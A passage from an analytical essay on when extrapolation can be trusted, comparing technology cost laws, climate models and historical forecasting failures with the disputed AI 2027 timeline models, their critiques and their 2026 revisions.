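These experiments make Engelke's explanation more precise. Learned models can apply a pattern in a new place, but FourCastNet could not forecast a storm stronger than any of its kind in the training data. Translocation will help less as the planet warms, because models have no data from anywhere hotter than the hottest places. In *AI/ML climate magic?*, Rasmus (2026) similarly objects to using learned models to add local detail to climate projections, because the models' training data don't represent a warmer climate.

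### Trends that lasted without a mechanism

Technology costs are the best evidence that people can extrapolate without knowing a mechanism. In its general form, Moore's law says that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. *Wright's law* makes cost depend on experience instead of time:

cost = A·x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, and A and w are fitted constants. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled, which corresponds to w = 0.32. The formula is a power law without a floor, like Kaplan's scaling laws.

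In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and electronics, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Starting from an early year, and then from each year after it, they fitted six formulas to the data up to that point and forecast the cost in every later year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. The errors grew steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead. The square root of the error in the logarithm of cost rose by about 0.025 for each additional year.

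The two laws did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost fall as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. Which law is right doesn't matter to a forecaster who expects production to keep growing at the same rate, but it does matter to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels, because extra production would lower the cost under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

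J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond went further in 2016 by working out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, in which each year adds the usual decline plus a random shock of typical size K. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead, fitted to m yearly changes, has an error in the logarithm with a variance of about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

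The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the trend exactly. For a technology with K = 0.15 and 20 years of data, a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of 0.58 in the logarithm of the cost, so the actual cost should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the forecast roughly two times in three. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the factor is 2.6.

Farmer and Lafond checked a refined version of this formula against past forecasts for 53 technologies. After they adjusted for each technology's K and the forecast horizon, the errors all followed nearly the same distribution. They could therefore estimate how reliable an extrapolation was without knowing why costs fall. But they had dropped 13 other technologies that showed no significant improvement, and such databases tend to contain technologies that succeeded. In 2018 Lafond and other colleagues developed a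 similar method for Wright's law, and it worked reasonably well on 51 products and technologies.

In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from two fitted trends, Moore's law and Wright's law, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The fitted trends' forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges contained the actual cost more often. Nearly all the forecasts, by either method, underestimated progress.

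More detailed models can do worse than a trend. Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from models that combine the economy, energy and climate. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. These models did not derive the cost of solar panels from physics, but their developers had added seemingly reasonable limits, such as a minimum cost, that were wrong.

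Trends also fail, sometimes suddenly. The clock speed of computer processors doubled about every two years in the 1990s and reached 3 gigahertz in 2002. Extending that trend for ten years would have given about 100 gigahertz, but processors in 2012 ran at about 4. Engineers could explain that speeds had been able to rise because each smaller transistor needed a lower voltage, and that below a certain voltage transistors leak too much current, a limit that did not show in a graph of past clock speeds.

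Moore's law, Wright's law and Marin's forecast of a training run 300 times larger than those it was fitted to were all accurate, and in each case whatever drove the trend kept working in much the same way. Extrapolating the pre-1970 temperature trend failed because the balance between pollution and greenhouse gases was about to change.

### Knowing the mechanism and still being wrong

A physics-based calculation needs correct inputs, correct parameters, and every process that matters. Calculations in fields with well-established laws have failed to meet each of these requirements at least once.

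A forecast based on a known mechanism can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. NASA's engineers used Newton's laws to steer the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One program gave figures for the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but another read them as newton-seconds, an error of a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft came within about 57 kilometres of the surface of Mars instead of the planned 226, and was lost.

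A forecast can fail even when the mechanism is known if one of its parameters is wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the heavier one, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for the reaction. The designers had the physics of fusion right, but they had in effect set one reaction rate near zero without measuring it at the right energies.

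A forecast based on a known mechanism can still be wrong if it leaves out an important process. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons destroys ozone. By 1984 the US National Research Council expected an eventual worldwide loss of 2 to 4%. The next year, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. The calculations behind the council's forecast had included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, ice clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the surface of their particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly once the Sun returns.

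An older case shows how misleading an error range can be. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated Earth's age by assuming that it began as molten rock and had been cooling by conduction ever since. For a solid body, the age is

t = T²/(πκG²)

T is the starting temperature, G is how fast the temperature rises with depth today, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. With Thomson's values of about 3,900°C, 36°C per kilometre and 37 square metres a year, the formula gives an age of 98 million years. Thomson allowed for errors in these measurements and gave a range of 20 to 400 million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

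Thomson's equation was right for a solid Earth, but hot rock deep in the planet flows slowly and carries heat upward, which keeps the temperature gradient steep for much longer. In 1895 the engineer John Perry pointed out that better heat transport inside Earth would allow an age of billions of years. Thomson's range covered uncertainty in his three numbers but not the chance that the equation didn't apply. Farmer and Lafond's ranges come from the record of past forecasts, so they include errors of this kind, at least those that were common in their data.

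Thomson made a similar error about the future. He thought the Sun could not keep shining for many millions of years more "unless sources now unknown to us" existed, and nuclear fusion turned out to be such a source.

### When does a model deserve trust beyond its data?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that we should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as projecting global temperature in 2100 to within a degree. Asking whether it is true makes little sense, she argued, because every model contains simplifications that scientists know to be false. A good match with past data is evidence that a model is adequate only if an inadequate model would probably not have matched. By that standard, climate models' match with twentieth-century warming is weak evidence, as we saw earlier. FourCastNet's scores on ordinary weather were no evidence that it could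 forecast Category 5 storms, because the version that failed to forecast them scored equally well.

In 2017 the climate scientist Reto Knutti and the philosophers Christoph Baumberger and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn set out three reasons to trust a climate model's long-term projections:

- it matches observations
- its results agree with those of other models
- established knowledge, such as the laws of physics, supports it

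They stressed that meeting all three criteria doesn't guarantee a correct projection. Matching observations isn't enough on its own, because nobody can yet observe the climate of 2100, and a relation that held in the past may change. Background knowledge gives a reason to expect the relation to hold. Scaling laws do well on the first criterion and poorly on the third.

Parker also questioned the second reason, arguing in 2011 that agreement among climate models has no special weight by itself, because modelling centres share ideas and methods and nobody chose the set of models to cover all the plausible possibilities. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that the learned weather models tended to miss the same records, perhaps because they were trained on the same data.

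The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argued in 2021 that climate models have to represent physical processes, and that replacing their cloud formulas with neural networks makes projections less reliable. The networks she examined often failed in climates warmer than the ones they were trained on, which she attributed to their lack of any representation of the physical process.

A later experiment suggests that a small amount of physics may be enough. In 2024, Tom Beucler and colleagues gave similar networks relative humidity as an input instead of the absolute amount of water vapour. In a warmer climate, the absolute amount goes far beyond the training data, while relative humidity stays in nearly the same range. The networks then worked much better in climates they had not been trained on. They still did not represent how clouds form, but the researchers had used physics to choose an input that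 turned extrapolation into something close to interpolation. Manabe and Wetherald relied on the same regularity when they assumed fixed relative humidity.

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues argued in 2014 that a nearly correct mechanism can mislead forecasters. They used two formulas for the number of fish in a pond, whose predictions for the next time step never differ by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the system is chaotic, so small differences roughly double at each step, and after about eight steps the two forecasts can be almost as far apart as the scale allows. A forecaster who used the slightly wrong formula to calculate probabilities instead of a single number could still be confidently wrong.

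Eric Winsberg and William Mark Goodwin replied in 2016 that this example has little bearing on climate projections, because the forecasters in the fish example wanted to know the exact state of a chaotic system, while climate scientists mostly project averages over decades. Their reply works well for global mean temperature, which energy balance constrains, but less well for regional rainfall.

Extrapolation can be circular. Toxicologists test a chemical on rats to learn whether it will harm people, but to be sure that rats are a good guide, they seem to need the answer for people first. In 2008, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed that researchers who know the steps by which a chemical causes harm can avoid this problem by comparing rats and people only at the steps where they are likely to differ. That takes much less knowledge than a full account of what happens in people.

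Climate scientists can do something similar for carbon dioxide. The molecule will absorb infrared the same way in 2100, so they can concentrate on steps that might change, such as the response of clouds. AI developers planning a training run 1,000 times larger have no agreed list of steps to check.

Jeremy Howick and colleagues objected in 2013 that our knowledge of mechanisms is often too incomplete for Steel's method. In the 1980s, for example, doctors knew that people who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their heartbeat is irregular, so they expected drugs that suppressed the irregular beats to save lives. In a trial that followed 1,498 patients for an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 who took two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats, but they also caused other, fatal disturbances of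 the heart's rhythm.

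## How is the climate comparison used in disputes over AI forecasts?

In disputes over AI forecasts, some people cite climate science as proof that scientists can forecast decades ahead, and others cite it as a standard that AI forecasts fail to meet. Most of these disputes are about when AI will reach a given level of ability. Scaling laws don't predict dates, so forecasters have to add assumptions about how quickly research will progress.

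### Arrhenius as a precedent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, wanted evidence that anyone can plan usefully for events decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, and Anna Salamon thought Arrhenius was an example. An early draft of their paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* credited him with extrapolating reasonably from known physics to predict the warming from doubled carbon dioxide to within 2°C. They cut the passage because they had no time to check it.

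The claim gave Arrhenius too much credit. His estimates of the warming from a doubling of CO2 were 2 to 3°C above the IPCC's best estimate, even though two large errors partly cancelled each other.

Muehlhauser later asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look into this and other cases, and they published their emails as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013). Sinick thought the science was sound, but found that Arrhenius had greatly underestimated how fast emissions would grow because he did not foresee how widely people would use fossil fuels. Arrhenius also expected warming to benefit humanity, and anyone who had burned more fuel on the strength of that forecast would have done harm. Sinick concluded that the case should make us less confident that predicting the far future is useful, although he called it a striking example of a controversial long-range prediction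 that came true. MIRI published a summary that likewise distinguished the impressive modelling from two errors that mattered for policy.

Sinick described these as surface impressions, and some of them are wrong. He thought Arrhenius had mostly ignored other influences on temperature, but Arrhenius did include the extra water vapour in warmer air. Sinick also discounted Ångström's objection because Arrhenius seemed the more accomplished scientist. The better reason to discount it is that Ångström's argument was about the wrong quantity. Sinick planned a closer study, but the emails end without one. It might have changed his mind, as reading *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about resource depletion, had done. He dismissed its young authors until he read the book and was impressed by how carefully they had qualified their claims.

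Even so, the distinction between predicting physics and predicting what people will do is valid, and it weakens Arrhenius as a precedent for AI. The date on which a company will build a future system depends on money, chips and research decisions. Forecasting that date is more like forecasting emissions, which Arrhenius got wrong, than like calculating the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide.

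Climate scientists now use scenarios to account for human choices. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took the IPCC's socio-economic pathways as one model for the AI scenarios it developed between August 2024 and April 2025, which began with a list of 25 factors that could shape AI's development. Scenarios make explicit the conditions a forecast assumes. Once climate scientists have chosen an emissions path, they can calculate the warming from it, but AI forecasters have to use their judgment both to choose the conditions and to estimate how AI would develop under them.

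### "Imagine if climate researchers did this"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. They also published a statistical forecast, with its code, to support the story.

In a 2025 online discussion of that forecast, a critic asked readers to imagine a climate model in which carbon's effect on the environment became somewhere between twice and infinitely many times as large in 2028, because the researchers thought this might be happening on Jupiter. Jupiter stood for human beings, since the forecasters had partly justified an acceleration in AI progress by considering which tasks people find hard, and language models are not people. The critic also complained that two assumptions about acceleration almost entirely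 determined the forecast date, while the public presentation left them to the appendices.

One of the forecasters replied that climate is inherently better suited to grounded quantitative modelling, and that even climate scientists seem to disagree about parameters for qualitative reasons. Intelligence analysts and prediction markets also rely on intuitive estimates, often with useful results. The forecaster's main argument was that people need some estimate of when powerful AI will arrive, that nobody can make one without guessing several parameters, and that a published model at least lets others see the guesses.

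The forecaster was right that climate scientists disagree about parameters, such as those for clouds. But climate scientists can test a disputed cloud feedback against satellite data, the temperature record and ancient climates, while the AI forecasters had one short series of test results. Another participant argued that intuition is only as reliable as the process that formed it, and that forecasters get little feedback about unprecedented events. This participant would still make forecasts, but would give a range of medians whenever there was no good reason to choose, say, 40 over 50.

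### A curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal made the most detailed criticism in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which concentrates on a single curve.

The curve extends measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then gave a weight of 45% to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. If T₀ is the first doubling time, all the doublings together take

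T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T₀/0.1 = 10T₀

That is 45 months. The horizon after t months is

H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon and α is the 10% reduction. The exponent is about −6.6, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that has the same start. Both columns leave out a further assumption, that AI will speed up AI research.

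| Months from start | Doubling time constant | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | About 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves are still close after a year. By Todd's figures, the actual horizon in April 2026 was three hours, which is above both curves and is little evidence of which shape is right.

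The forecasters followed the curve only up to the horizon they thought a "superhuman coder" would need, meaning an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One forecaster set this horizon at 1.5 months of human work and another at 10 years. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the accelerating curve passes the first after 29 months and the second after 37. The two horizons differ by a factor of 80, but the dates differ by only eight months. On the ordinary exponential, the dates differ by more than two years.

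titotal pointed out that the starting horizon doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) objects that this test changes the starting horizon but not the doubling time, which is linked to it. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. By this rule, the 15-nanosecond system would have a doubling time of about 16 years, and the curve would take more than 160 years to reach infinity. The objection is fair, but the rule assumes that the curve has the right shape, which is the point in dispute.

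### Was there a reason for the curve?

The forecasters had offered several reasons for the acceleration, and titotal found all of them weak:

- **Long tasks need similar skills.** The forecasters guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each jump is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess agrees with the 10%. But no measurement supported it, and titotal thought long tasks might be especially hard for language models, which have fewer examples of them to learn from.
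- **Progress had sped up.** METR found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with 7 months for 2019–2025. METR itself warned that this could be a one-time gain.
- **Companies were releasing models sooner after training them.** By titotal's reasoning, this would make recent progress look faster than it was. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to drop the argument.

To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Six curves based on different stories about AI progress put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

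The two fits diverge, as the straight line and the logarithm did for carbon dioxide's forcing in the last section. Carbon dioxide's absorption spectrum settles which of those to use, but there is no equivalent for time horizons.

In the climate formula ΔT = ΔF/λ, warming also grows without limit, but only as λ approaches zero, and several kinds of evidence put λ at around 1.3. In the *AI 2027* formula, by contrast, every positive α produces an infinity, and there was no independent evidence for α.

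### Corrections and a defence

Running the forecast backwards, much as climate modellers do in a hindcast, exposed a programming error. The code assumed that AI help would make research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed, and it multiplied the speed by the same ratio at each step in between. The factor was therefore 3.06 at the halfway point. For dates far enough in the past, it fell below 1, as if researchers in 2022 had worked more slowly than they would have without AI. Lifland had meant to apply equal ratios only to the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5 and gives a halfway factor of 1.87.

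Correcting this error moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With further corrections, some from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Lifland also agreed that a graph the team had shared widely did not represent the model. A second forecasting method began by fitting an S-shaped curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but titotal found that the simulation never used the result. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, which Lifland described as "informed" by the fit.

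The team kept the accelerating curve. In their reply, they argued that it deserved more than its original 45%, because an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The original forecast had mentioned this argument without endorsing it. Even if the argument is right, it applies only near the end of the curve, and it doesn't explain why the acceleration should already have begun in 2025 or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Lifland separately estimated how hard successive doublings would be, and by those estimates the formula accelerates too early. He kept it because he found no better formula that was equally simple.

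The larger disagreement is about whether anyone should use such a model. According to titotal, people in physics generally want a strong conceptual justification or a good match with data before they act on a model's predictions, and this model had neither. In titotal's view, people should instead choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answered that everyone relies on some forecast. They argued that a student deciding whether to spend three years at law school has to assume something about how soon AI will do legal work, and that refusing to name a probability only hides the assumption. They compared their scenario to war games, which can prepare officers without predicting the course of a war.

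The forecasters have a point about decisions, but a forecast can be worth making and still deserve little confidence. The code and simulated probability curves could easily have made the method look closer to climate modelling than it was. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves had become more critical of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement about acceleration. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

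### The update of November 2026

The project also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised that figure to about 75% in July. Their forecasts moved in both directions over this period. The table shows the direction of these changes better than their size because its milestones differ.

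| Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's settings) | August 2027 |
| The same, after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 |
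| November 2026 | The same (all forecasters) | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the last one. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

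The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

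Lifland and colleagues then made several new forecasts. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's figure of 1.7 gave February 2027. The IPCC similarly gave more weight to climate models that matched observed warming, but it could also check the result against separate evidence about feedbacks. Lifland and colleagues were relying on a small minority of runs from a model that had just been badly wrong.

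This counts against reading titotal's critique as a reason to expect slow progress. It also casts some doubt on titotal's opinion that AI could not set off runaway progress through better software alone, although a factor of 1.7 is far from a runaway. It doesn't show that the 2025 curve was right, because the new dates rest mostly on different measurements and have yet to arrive. We would expect large revisions within a few months if titotal was right that the forecasts understated their uncertainty.

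Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. When Schneider revisited his 1971 climate projection, he could use the physics to identify specific omissions. The AI forecasters could adjust many parameters, but had no established theory for working out which one was wrong.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes what METR's finding implies in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, noting that the finding concerns the automation of AI research. Whether an automated researcher would soon surpass experts in every other field is a separate question, and people who expect slow progress often think that a shortage of data from those fields will hold AI back. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration.

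Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's results to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work and 177 times Google's, implying horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam attributes much of the gap to METR's tests, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his findings and METR's could both be true.

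### Are scaling laws only fitted lines?

Nathan Garland, who teaches applied mathematics and physics at Griffith University in Australia, made a more general objection in 2025. He argued that the scaling laws AI companies rely on are only lines fitted to data, while some other scaling laws follow from physics.

Engineers' use of wind tunnels shows what the difference means in practice. Air flows around a small model in the same pattern as around a full-sized aircraft if the *Reynolds number* is the same:

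Re = ρvL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, v its speed, L the size of the aircraft and μ the air's viscosity. A one-tenth scale model therefore needs air moving ten times as fast. For an airliner landing at 70 metres a second, that would be 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and shock waves would change the flow completely. Engineers know from the same physics that they can compress or cool the air instead. AI developers have no similar formula for what to hold constant when they make a model larger, or for when a small model stops being a good guide.

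Garland's distinction is correct, but it doesn't determine how much to trust a particular fitted line. Marin's forecast came from a fitted curve and was accurate to 0.2%. In notes on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, Muehlhauser and Sinick record the suggestion that a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide might predict better than sophisticated climate models. The line fitted to carbon dioxide in the third section gives this some support, although the choice of carbon dioxide as the variable came from physics. Marin's curve and the *AI 2027* curve are both fitted lines in Garland's sense, but they differ in how well they can be tested. Marin's team could train a large model and compare its loss with the forecast, whereas 2027 will happen only once, so nobody can measure how often a superhuman coder would arrive that year.
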